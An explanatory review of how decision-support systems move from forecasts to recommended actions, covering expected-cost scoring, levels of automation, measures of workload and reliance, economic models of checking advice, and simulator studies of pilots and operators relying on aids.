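# From AI forecasts to recommended options: effects on workload, reliance and decisions in operations

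## How a forecast becomes a recommended option

Decision-support systems are computer programs that help people make choices at work, such as how much stock to order, which train to hold or whether to salt the roads tonight. Some provide only a forecast, which is an estimate of what will happen. Others use a forecast and a goal to propose one action, called a recommendation, or several actions for a person to choose from, called an option set. The options in a set may be ranked or unranked. When a person makes or approves each decision before it takes effect, engineers say there is a human in the loop.

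The usual argument for recommended options is that they save effort because the system does more of the choosing. This may be true, but someone still has to judge whether to accept the proposal, which also takes effort, and a person who has accepted proposals for months may later choose differently from one who chose unaided. It is therefore a hypothesis that recommended options make deciding easier over time. Whether they improve decisions is a separate question, and the best outcome there is complementarity, in which the person and system together do better than either alone.

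### From data to a scored list of actions

Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, describe the problem with three ingredients. There are past records of the uncertain quantity that matters, y, such as demand for a product. There are records of other things observed at the same time, x, such as recent sales or web searches. And there is a decision, z, whose cost c(z, y) depends on how the uncertain quantity turns out. Machine learning has mostly concentrated on predicting y from x. A good decision needs something more, the action with the lowest average cost across all the values that y might still take, given today's x:

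expected cost of z = sum over all outcomes y of (probability of y given x) × c(z, y)

A system that computes this for every available action has a scored list, and the recommendation is the action at the top.

One of their methods reaches the scored list without ever producing a single best guess. It finds the past days most like today, works out what each action would have cost on each of those days, and picks the action with the lowest total. More often, planners take a best guess and optimise as though it were certain, and Bertsimas and Kallus simulated what that costs. In a made-up network of five warehouses serving twelve locations, last-minute production cost more than production in advance. Decisions that rested on one predicted demand figure soon stopped improving as the data grew, and they stayed worse than the best possible ones, because they ignored the uncertainty that remained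 after the prediction. The methods that kept the whole range of outcomes approached the optimum. (With fewer than about 64 records, simply averaging over all past demand and ignoring x was hard to beat.)

The gain can be large on real data too. For a media distributor that ships about a billion units a year, Bertsimas and Kallus report that their approach closed 88% of the gap between a baseline and perfect foresight. That figure measures how good the computed orders were, not what a buyer would do on receiving them.

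Some actions also change the outcome being forecast. Price affects demand, for example, so a system that recommends prices needs a demand forecast for each candidate price. But historical records contain demand only at prices that were actually charged.

### A worked example, with invented figures

Suppose a town must decide each afternoon whether to send out its salt trucks. Salting all roads costs $1,000 and, to keep things simple, prevents any loss from ice. Salting only the bridges costs $400. A freeze causes $5,000 in losses if crews have salted nothing and $1,500 if they have salted only the bridges. The forecast gives a 30% chance of freezing.

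Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $5,000 = $1,500. Salting the bridges has an expected cost of $400 + 0.3 × $1,500 = $850, and salting everything costs $1,000 whatever the weather. Salting the bridges is therefore the cheapest option on average. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Action | Cost if no freeze | Cost if freeze | Expected at 12% | Expected at 30% | Expected at 39% | Expected at 45% |
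|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $5,000 | $600 | $1,500 | $1,950 | $2,250 |
| Bridges only | $400 | $1,900 | $580 | $850 | $985 | $1,075 |
| All roads | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Doing nothing is cheapest below about 11%, salting the bridges is cheapest between about 11% and 40%, and salting all roads is cheapest above 40%.

Suppose the dispatcher's screen shows only "salt the bridges", whether the forecast is 12% or 39%. At 12% the runner-up is to stay at home, which costs only $20 more, while at 39% it is to salt everything, which costs $15 more. If a driver calls to say that the side streets are getting slick, the dispatcher has information the model may not have, but cannot tell from the screen whether it is enough to change the choice, or which option was the runner-up before the call.

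The screen doesn't show the assumed costs either. Someone previously entered $1,500 as the loss from a freeze when only the bridges are salted. If the true figure tonight is above $2,000, perhaps because a big match will fill the side streets with cars, salting all roads is the better choice at a 30% chance of a freeze. Nothing on the screen gives the dispatcher a reason to check the figure.

A bare forecast also has gaps, especially when it is a single number. *Decision Guidance with Probabilistic Road Forecasts* (Odbert and Shapland, 2018), from the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, compares a single temperature forecast with a probability of freezing for the same night in two real cases. In Norfolk, the forecast minimum road temperature was 3°C, which points to no action, but the probability of freezing was 10%, which Odbert and Shapland translate as "be ready". In Herefordshire,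 the minimum was 0.5°C, close enough to zero that a cautious engineer might treat the road, but the probability of freezing was 0%. They also ask at what probability someone should act. A weather model alone cannot answer this, because the answer depends on the costs. With the invented costs above, the threshold would be about 11%, so the Norfolk night would fall just below it.

A more detailed forecast also allows more options. In Odbert and Shapland's example of fog at Heathrow airport, a yes-or-no forecast leads to a planned landing rate of either 44 or 27 aircraft an hour. If the forecast gives the likelihood of fog instead, controllers can also plan for 38 or 30.

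### Four stages, and levels within them

Research on automation has a standard way to distinguish forecasts from recommendations. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A forecast belongs to the second stage and a recommendation to the third. In the salting example, road sensors acquire information, and the weather model analyses it to produce a 30% chance of ice. The step from 30% to "salt the bridges" selects an action, and driverless trucks that set off at dusk would carry it out.

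Within each stage the machine can do more or less. For action selection the levels run roughly as follows:

- The system lists every possible action.
- It narrows the list to a few.
- It suggests one.
- It goes ahead with its choice unless a person vetoes it.

Offering a set of options is one of the lower levels of automation, and recommending a single option is one step above it. At the veto level, it is debatable whether the human is still in the loop, because an action can take effect without anyone approving it, for example while the dispatcher is away from the desk.

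The stages are partly independent, so a town can fully automate its forecast and still leave a person to choose the roads. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the sensing, analysing, choosing and acting the machine does. A system has a higher degree if it works at a higher level within a stage or extends to a later stage. This definition ranks some systems but provides no common scale, so there is no way to say whether a tool that forecasts very well but proposes no options is more automated than one that forecasts crudely but offers a short list.

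The boundary matters for situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. A dispatcher given a probability has to think about the weather to choose what to do, but one told to "salt the bridges" can finish the shift without doing so. In simulator studies, the risk when automation fails is higher at stage three than at stage two.

For this reason, some designers try to limit how far the system automates the choice of action. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions, a control-room tool for an electricity transmission operator. It gives the operator evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional tool would offer one proposal to accept or reject. They credit this format with reducing both blind acceptance and needless rejection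 of advice. The rationale is sensible, but it remains to be seen how far evidence from control rooms supports it.

Researchers dispute how much the stages and levels predict. In a published exchange with Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, because the models are based on human information processing and the outcomes probably depend on more than that. The scheme describes what a system does better than it predicts what an experienced operator will do with it.

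### Measuring workload

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) sorts workload measures into three groups: people's own ratings, bodily signals such as heart rate variability, and performance, either on the task itself or on a second task done alongside it.

The most common rating scale is the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index). *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, an evaluation of hospital infusion pumps with critical care nurses, reproduces a version in which people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original questionnaire also had people weight the six scales, but most researchers now use the raw ratings. The scale therefore mixes how hard the work was with how well people think they did and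 how frustrated they were. A recommendation could lower one of these and raise another.

A second task can measure spare mental capacity. An experimenter might ask the dispatcher to answer radio calls while choosing which roads to salt, and time the replies. Slow replies suggest that choosing the roads leaves little attention to spare. Reply times have an advantage over ratings because they have a true zero and a difference of two seconds is the same size anywhere on the scale.

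These measures often disagree. Matthews and colleagues compared NASA-TLX ratings with performance on ten measures from demanding tasks, such as long watch-keeping and simulated driving. People who did worse reported higher overall workload on only four of the ten, with weak correlations of −0.21 to −0.35.

*Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) partly explains why workload ratings and performance can disagree. In three experiments, Yeh and Wickens found that ratings depend more on how many tasks a person is doing at once than on how strongly those tasks compete for the same mental resources. They also found that conditions that lead people to invest more effort improve performance but raise workload ratings too. Ratings and performance can also disagree when tasks are very easy or very hard, because performance stays near its ceiling or floor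 even as effort changes.

A recommendation with a short explanation gives the dispatcher one more thing to read and judge, so her workload rating may rise even as her decision improves. Her decision time may instead drop from two minutes to ten seconds, either because the choice became easier or because she stopped checking the recommendations. Measuring her spare attention with a second task does not separate these explanations, because both free up attention. Any one of these measures is therefore hard to interpret alone, and a fall in workload means little without evidence of what happened to the decisions.

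Decision burden is the total workload of choosing over repeated decisions. Multiplying a single workload rating by the number of decisions doesn't measure it, because the effort per decision may shrink with practice or grow with fatigue. A questionnaire at the end of a one-hour session measures workload, but studying burden requires measuring again later.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decisions follow the system's advice. It is a behavior, so it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. For example, someone may have to use a system they distrust. In operations, the most convenient measure of reliance is adherence, the share of recommendations that people follow. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override.

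High adherence can be good or bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to distinguish the two. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Counting these is better than counting agreement, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed the decision. A dispatcher who would have salted the bridges anyway has agreed with the system without relying on it.

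To close the gap, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the advice, then decide again, which allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their answer when they were right and the system was wrong. For quantities, the weight of advice is the share of the distance to the recommendation that a person moves. A buyer who planned to order 100 units, saw a recommendation of 140 and ordered 120 has a weight of 0.5. The drawback of having people decide first is that a working dispatcher may well see the recommendation before forming her own view, and having to commit to an answer first may itself change how much she relies on the system.

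Experiments mostly score advice against a known right answer, but operational decisions under uncertainty may not have one in the same sense, which makes it harder to say when a recommendation was wrong. In the salting example, salting only the bridges is the best choice at a 30% chance of freezing, but it is never the best choice in hindsight. If the night freezes, the town should have salted everything, and if it doesn't, the town should have salted nothing. An analyst who judged by outcomes would record a dispatcher who followed this sound recommendation all winter as over-relying every night. Fair scoring has to use what the system and the person could have known at the time, including the probability and the costs, and most logs of accepted and rejected recommendations don't contain all of that.

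Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance one interaction at a time and that few follow how it develops. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, many of them crowd workers with no stake in the result, and these participants may not rely on AI the way experienced dispatchers do.

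## Theory: when a recommendation saves effort and when it adds to it

A dispatcher who accepts a recommendation without checking it may be careless, or she may have judged correctly that checking it was not worth the effort. Economists and operations researchers have modelled this judgement. They have also modelled how many options a system should offer, how people combine its advice with what they already know, and what it should recommend when people will follow only some of its advice. Each model depends heavily on one or two assumptions that may not hold in a shop or a control room.

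### When checking advice pays

Let r be the system's reliability, meaning the share of its recommendations that are right. Let d be the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, and L the loss if the error goes through. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − r) × d × L > cost of checking

The left-hand side is the average loss that one check prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that d = 0.6 and L = $1,000. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30 if the system is right 95% of the time, and $120 if it is right 80% of the time. If a check takes $40 of the dispatcher's time, she should check the less accurate system's advice and accept the other's without checking.

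Near the threshold, about 93% with these figures, a more reliable system can therefore lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose an upgrade raises the system's reliability from 92% to 94%. At 92% a check is worth $48, so she checks, misses 40% of the errors and makes a wrong decision 3.2% of the time. At 94% a check is worth only $36, so she stops checking and makes a wrong decision 6% of the time, nearly twice as often. The average cost still falls, from $72 a night to $60, because she no longer spends time on checks.

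In the same example, most of the saving in effort comes from accepting the recommendation unchecked. Suppose that working out the choice unaided takes $50 of the dispatcher's time. If she accepts the 95% system's advice without checking it, she saves nearly all of that. With the 80% system, she spends $40 on the check and, on the 12% of nights when it turns up an error, another $50 on working out the choice herself. That averages $46, so the recommendation saves her $4. If a proper check took as long as working out the choice unaided, the recommendation would add to her work.

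There is some evidence that people weigh things up this way. As summarised in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people over-relied on AI predictions even when given explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that this was a choice, in which people compared the effort of checking a prediction with the ease of accepting it. On that view, an explanation helps only if it makes checking easier. A salting screen that showed the runner-up and the assumed costs might cut the cost of a check to $10, which would make it worth checking even the 95% system.

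The rule is too simple in several ways. For instance, the dispatcher rarely bears the whole loss. If she bears only a quarter of the $1,000, perhaps as blame or extra work, checking the 80% system is worth $30 to her and $120 to the town, so she will skip a check that the town would want her to make.

Errors also come in clusters. A faulty road sensor might make half of the recommendations wrong for a week, making a check worth $300 that week. A dispatcher who goes by the yearly average accuracy of 95% has no reason to check until she learns that this week is different.

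The chance of spotting an error, d, also depends on practice. If someone stops checking and her d drops from 0.6 to 0.3, the value of a check on a system that is right 90% of the time falls from $60 to $30, which is below its cost. She would then be right not to check, but only because her earlier lack of checking had made her worse at it.

She also has to know r, but her work may prevent her from learning it. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account from the business school ESMT Berlin, describes Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan's model of this problem. In the model, a person sees how a case turns out only if she acts on it. A doctor who overrules advice to take a biopsy never learns what the biopsy would have found. She may therefore keep overruling a better machine, at least some of the time, even if she has no prejudice against machines.

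### Spending attention where it pays

The rule above assumes that a check is all or nothing and takes a fixed amount of effort. Rational inattention, an approach that the economist Christopher Sims developed from 2003, assumes that people can choose how much attention to give, and that the effort rises with the amount of uncertainty removed. People therefore look hardest where the answer is in doubt and matters, and they don't look at all where a hunch is good enough.

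Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used this approach to study decisions in which a machine contributes part of the answer. In their model the machine's input is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and taking it in requires no effort. The person then decides how much attention to give to whatever remains uncertain. Under these assumptions, the input always improves overall accuracy but can make certain errors, such as false positives, more frequent. It can also lead the person to put in more effort when she is most short of attention, for example because she is under time pressure or doing several things at once.

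That last result is surprising, because those are the people a tool is supposed to relieve. A similar, invented example shows how it happens. Suppose roads freeze on 10% of nights, and only when they are wet, which they are on 20% of nights. Suppose also that salting needlessly is as bad as missing a freeze. A busy dispatcher can spare only enough attention to become 85% sure whether the roads will freeze tonight. She does better by never salting and never thinking about it, because she is then right 90% of the time.

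If she then gets a sensor that shows whether the roads are wet, she knows there will be no ice on dry nights. On wet nights the chance of ice is 50%, and studying the forecast would make her 85% sure, so she starts to study it. Her accuracy rises from 90% to 97%, and missed freezes fall from 10% of nights to 1.5%. But she salts needlessly on 1.5% of nights, which she never did before, and she now has to think hard one night in five.

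For a dispatcher with time to spare, the sensor instead reduces effort. If she has enough attention to become 99% sure, she was already studying the forecast every night, and the sensor lets her skip the dry nights. Her total effort, measured as the uncertainty she has to remove herself, falls by about half. Workplace Insight's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases workload for people*, a trade-press report on the study by Boyacı and colleagues, says that effort also falls, and all types of error become rarer, when the machine's input tends to confirm what the person expected.

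The result that accuracy always improves assumes that the machine's input is accurate and takes no effort to absorb, and that the person spends her remaining attention well. A fallible recommendation doesn't meet the first condition, because she may have to check it. The input in the example is also information rather than a proposed action, and it is useful partly because it shows which nights need thought. A screen that displayed only "don't salt" or "salt the bridges" would not show this unless it also indicated how close the decision was.

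### How many options to offer

Since one recommendation may miss what the person wants, a system can offer several. Dong and colleagues study how many it should offer. In their model of online shopping, a customer describes what she wants, an AI assistant lists n products, and she picks one. Products and tastes are points on a sphere with d dimensions, one for each feature that matters, and a product is worth more to her the closer it is to her taste.

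The customer pays two costs. Describing her taste takes effort, which rises with the amount of information she gives. Searching the list takes effort too, which rises with the logarithm of its length. Her payoff is

value of the best product on the list − λs × log n − λc × information in her description

where λs and λc set the price of searching and of describing. With a logarithmic cost, going from one option to two takes as much effort as going from four to eight.

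The best list length depends on whether describing preferences or searching the list takes less effort. If describing takes little effort, the system should recommend a single product. If it takes enough effort, the user should describe nothing and search a longer list. In between, when the assistant draws products at random from its estimate of her taste, she should give a partial description and search a list of several products. The best length then grows exponentially with the number of features d, as e^(αd), where α depends on the effort of describing and searching. For 15 features and α = 0.15, Dong and colleagues report a best length of 15 products, though their formula gives about nine.

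The middle case disappears if the designers tune the assistant to put more weight on the customer's description. With many features, the best policy is then either a precise description with one recommendation or no description with a long list, whichever takes less effort. So the model does not support a short list of three or four as a general rule.

An invented example shows how much the logarithm matters. Suppose each option has a 40% chance of suiting the person, independently of the others, and choosing a suitable one is worth $100. If each doubling of the list takes effort worth $12 to her, the best list has five options and gives her an average net gain of about $64. If each additional option takes that much effort, the best list has three options and the net gain is about $54. An operator who has to think through the consequences of each option separately, for example by tracing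 what each would do to the next hour's traffic, is probably closer to the second case.

The model also assumes that the options are independent draws and that the customer always spots the best one. In operations, a single model usually generates the whole list, so if someone has entered too low a loss for freezing side streets, all of the salting options will have the wrong scores and a longer list won't help. Instead of a shopper's tastes, a dispatcher has local knowledge, such as knowing that there is a big match tonight. By analogy, ticking a box for "heavy traffic expected" might save her more effort than reading extra options. Dong and colleagues leave the person free to choose anything on the list at her own cost, unlike experiments in which a system restricts the actions people may take.

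### Counting the same evidence twice

When a recommendation agrees with what a person already thought, she tends to feel surer, but this is justified only if the system used evidence that she didn't have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect it 70% of the time and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%. If both do, on independent evidence, it is 83%. If both rely entirely on the same X-ray, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who takes the two flags as independent will think it is 83%.

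Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues study what it does to the value of advice. In their model, a person and a system each estimate an unknown quantity from a number of cues, and the overlap λ is the share of the system's cues that the person already has. Accuracy is measured as precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error. The person knows how precise each estimate is but combines them as if no cues were shared. If general background knowledge and the person's own cues each have a precision of 1, and the system's cues have a precision of a, the average squared errors are

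- person alone: 1/2
- system alone: 1/(1 + a)
- person using the system: 1/(2 + a) + 2λa/(2 + a)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. With a weak system (a = 0.3) and an overlap of 67%, the person's error rises from 0.500 without the system to 0.511 with it. The system did contain new information, so her error would have fallen to 0.491 if she had allowed for the shared cues.

Amin and colleagues use "augmentation" for cases where the person does better with the system than without it, "impairment" for cases where she does worse with it, and "automation" for cases where the system does best by itself. The table applies their formulas to the three overlaps they plot. A system with a = 1 is as precise as the person.

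| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person using the system does best | System alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | a below 1.55 | a above 1.55 |
| 67% | a below 0.68 | a from 0.68 to 1.10 | a above 1.10 |
| 85% | a below 1 | never | a above 1 |

Even a weak system helps when the overlap is below one half. When it is above three quarters, with these precisions, the person and the system together never do best, whatever the system's quality. At any overlap, the system eventually does best alone if it keeps improving while people keep combining the evidence badly. Amin and colleagues call automation inevitable under those conditions, but this result depends on the person's mistake. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would always add something as long as she had cues that the system lacked.

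They conclude that developers should train systems to predict what people miss, and that user training or better interfaces could reduce double counting. How a system presents its advice probably matters as well. A bare recommendation doesn't show the dispatcher that it relies on the same road thermometer she checked an hour ago, whereas a forecast that listed its sources would give her a chance to allow for the overlap.

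This theory assumes that people treat shared evidence as independent and otherwise weigh it correctly. Experiments have found correlation neglect, but they have also found that people give advice too little weight. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, review research in which people often moved only part of the way from their first judgement towards the advice they received. People who discount advice in this way will double-count less, but they will also waste some of the new evidence. Amin and colleagues leave such other biases, and learning over repeated use, to future work. An experienced dispatcher, for example, may well have learned which evidence the system already uses.

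### Advice for people who will not always follow it

Most systems compute the best plan on the assumption that people will carry it out. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022; published in *Management Science* in January 2026) shows that the best plan can be bad advice if people follow only part of it. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she did before the system arrived. They then look for the recommendations that lead to the best results given θ and her old habits.

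Their small example has two steps, and they suggest reading it in medical terms. By habit, a doctor gives the standard treatment, and the patient ends up in a good state worth 1 in every later period. Each period counts half as much as the one before, so the total value is 0.50. The optimal plan starts with a new treatment that brings an early benefit of 0.1, then uses a particular follow-up to reach the same good state, for a total value of 0.55. But the doctor isn't used to the new treatment, and if she starts it and then returns to her usual follow-up, the patient ends up in a bad state worth −1 in every later period.

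Suppose she follows each recommendation half the time. In half of all cases she keeps to the standard treatment, for a value of 0.50. In a quarter she follows both steps and gets 0.55. In the remaining quarter she starts the new treatment but then reverts to habit, for a value of −0.45. The average is 0.275, a little over half of what she achieved without advice. By Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula for the plan's value, she would have to follow more than 95% of the recommendations for the plan to beat her old habits (they also give a threshold of 90%, which doesn't match the formula). Few real users come close to that. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mention a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations.

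In this example, when adherence is below the threshold, the system's best recommendation is the standard treatment. In general, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that a designer can compute the adjusted recommendations about as easily as ordinary ones, and that these change only at certain levels of adherence, so a rough estimate of θ is often enough.

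Partial adherence can also help. If the doctor's usual follow-up led to an even better state, worth 3 a period, following the same plan half the time would be worth 0.775, more than either the plan or her habits alone. This complementarity comes about by luck, because the doctor in the model knows nothing that the system doesn't. Real people often override recommendations for a reason.

The results depend on the assumption that people depart from the advice at a fixed rate and fall back on a known habit when they do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that their recommendations remain best if the departures are random from one period to the next, or if they are the worst possible ones given a minimum level of adherence. They don't show this for people who decide at random once whether to follow the advice and then stick to that decision, and the difference can be large. If half of the doctors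 follow the optimal plan at every step and the other half ignore it completely, adherence is still 50%, but the average value is now 0.525, which is better than no advice. A log that records only the share of recommendations followed would look the same in both cases.

Liu and Sinchaisri extend the idea of adjusting advice to an employee who gets a recommendation from her company's system and may also ask a personal AI assistant. If the company can predict what the assistant will recommend, it can shift its own advice in the opposite direction. For example, if the right order is 100 units, the assistant will suggest 120, and the employee averages the two recommendations, the company's system should recommend 80. But if she doesn't consult the assistant, she may order 80. In an online forecasting experiment with 69 participants, a simple version of this policy reduced the average error compared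 with unadjusted advice, but didn't eliminate it.

Such adjustments raise a problem that neither model covers. An employee who discovers that her system recommends 80 when it has calculated 100 has good reason to trust it less, and the estimate of how she responds to advice will then be out of date. This is less of a problem when adherence-aware advice recommends a simpler plan that people can carry out. But a doctor who is always advised to continue as before gets no practice with the new treatment, so her adherence may never reach the level at which the better plan would be worth recommending.

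## Simulator experiments: information displays against recommended actions

Simulators let researchers study how people respond to bad advice without endangering anyone. Experimenters can put several groups through the same situation with different displays, make the advice wrong at a chosen moment and count the errors. Since at least 1990, researchers have used this method to compare information displays, which show a state or a prediction and leave the choice of action to the person, with command displays, which recommend the action.

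A system can give wrong advice while appearing to work, or it can break down and leave people to do the job unaided. Someone may cope well with one kind of failure and badly with the other, and few of the experiments tested both.

### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Crocoll and Coury (1990) ran one of the earliest comparisons. Students identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decided whether to engage them. Some saw the aid's identification of each aircraft, some saw a recommended action, and some saw both. When the aid was right, performance improved about equally in all three groups. When it was wrong, performance fell more among students who had seen a recommendation than among those who had seen only the identification.

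Sarter and Schroeder (2001) later tested the same contrast on professional pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tailplane, and the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose and adds power to recover from a wing stall, but pulls back and retracts the flaps to recover from a tailplane stall. In the experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, most of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that recommended what to do.

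The aids were right 70% of the time. Bragg, Basar, Sarter and colleagues (2002) report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% when the aid was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. If the 70% accuracy also held for the approaches behind these figures, pilots with an aid stalled about 39% of the time (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), more often than pilots without one. At the same stall rates, an aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. The real threshold is probably different, because pilots would follow a more reliable aid more readily.

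Bragg and colleagues give these rates by accuracy but not by display, so the 89% doesn't show how much harm the recommendations did compared with the ice display. Sarter and Schroeder report that wrong information hurt performance particularly when pilots had recommendations, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They conclude that an information display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

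Bragg and colleagues, more cautiously, think a recommendation may be preferable when a pilot must respond at once, as in a stall, even if the recommendation is sometimes wrong, because the pilot doesn't have to work out the right action from a diagnosis. They favor the information display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have severe consequences. These two rules conflict when a problem is urgent and a wrong action would have severe consequences, as in a stall close to the ground.

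### A poor route that pilots examined and still chose

Thunderstorms often force airline crews to change route in flight. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, one of three versions of a planning tool. All three showed the weather and calculated time and fuel for any route. With the sketching version, pilots drew each route themselves. With the on-request version, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The automatic version suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, and also included the sketching and on-request tools.

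Each pilot worked through the same four cases. In the third, the computer's automatic suggestion was poor by design. It treated the forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or direction.

| Case | What the computer favored | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
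|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fuel-efficient route close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | North, with a tailwind | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | A poor eastern route between two storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | North, slightly shorter, but the storm was drifting that way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The second case shows what a recommendation can add. Four pilots with the sketching version went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three in that group had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one pilot with the sketching version went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route needed.

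In the first case, the difference between the groups was very unlikely to be due to chance. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose it leg by leg, so they zoomed in on the point where the efficient route passed close to the storm, and six of the ten chose to stay farther away. Most of the other pilots looked at the computer's route on a national map and judged it acceptable. Either choice was reasonable, but the recommendation led pilots to consider whether a given route was acceptable instead of which route to choose.

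In the third case, the difference of one pilot against four could easily have arisen by chance, with only ten pilots in a group (Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30). The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, against five with the sketching version and three with the on-request version, so blind acceptance doesn't explain their choices. Several drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence in its last third and rejected it for that alone. They then returned to the computer's route without examining it as hard. One said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen. The one sketching pilot who picked the eastern route had also decided on a single criterion, choosing whichever next leg looked clearest,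 so people can make this error without a recommendation.

A recommendation therefore doesn't necessarily reduce workload. Here it seems to have prompted a search for alternatives, then served as the default when the search turned up a flaw. In a follow-up with 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, found that a suggestion shown early in people's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation as well as how they compare alternatives. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, address the same concern with a design that supports pilots through their own steps, from facts to options to risks, rather than starting from a recommended decision.

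### More automation and two ways to fail

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units in a simulated command-and-control task. They compared an aid that only supplied information with three that supported the decision to different degrees, up to recommending a single match. Each aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

Correct advice shortened decision times compared with working unaided. When the aids were right 80% of the time, wrong advice reduced accuracy more with the three decision aids than with the information aid. When they were right 60% of the time, the kind of aid made no difference to the loss. This fits the model of checking in the previous section, since people have good reason to keep checking an aid that is wrong 40% of the time, whatever form its advice takes.

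*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for supervisory control, in which a person watches an automatic process and steps in when something goes wrong. Students monitored a simulated life-support system. The simplest aid diagnosed faults, the next also recommended how to fix them, and the most automated one also carried out the repair. Students with a working aid did better on the main task and on a second task than those without one, and rated their workload lower. These gains depended on the degree of automation.

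When the aid broke down, the students who had used the most automated version had trouble doing the job unaided. But students over-relied on wrong advice with all three aids, and the degree of automation made no clear difference to how much they did so. This seems to conflict with the results from the aircraft and icing tasks. One possible reason is that each fault in such a system has a set repair, so a wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong action almost as directly as a wrong recommendation does. By contrast, a forecast of a 30% chance of ice doesn't determine which roads to salt.

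### Combining 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, including all of those above except the flight-planning studies. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have left out many of the experiments. Instead, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with unaided work at zero. They then ranked the same conditions by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

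Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well the two rankings match. It is +1 if the result always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus across experiments, weighting each one equally.

A study can have a high tau even if recommending an action added nothing to an information display. Suppose that one group works unaided, one has an information display and one has a recommendation. Both aided groups do significantly better than the unaided one but don't differ from each other. Two of the three pairs of groups are then in the expected order and the third is tied, which gives τ = +.82.

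| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Pattern as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, system working | 16 | +.51 | 12 better, 3 no change, 1 worse |
| Main task, after a breakdown | 9 | −.34 | 5 worse, 4 no worse |
| Second task, system working | 8 | +.29 | 3 better, 5 no change |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 lower, 4 no change, 2 higher |

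(The text of the paper gives the second-task correlation as +.03, but this is a misprint. The paper's own table has .291, which matches the average of the individual studies.)

On average, more automation went with better performance while the system worked and worse performance when people suddenly had to manage without it. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that no middle level of automation brings the benefits without the drawbacks.

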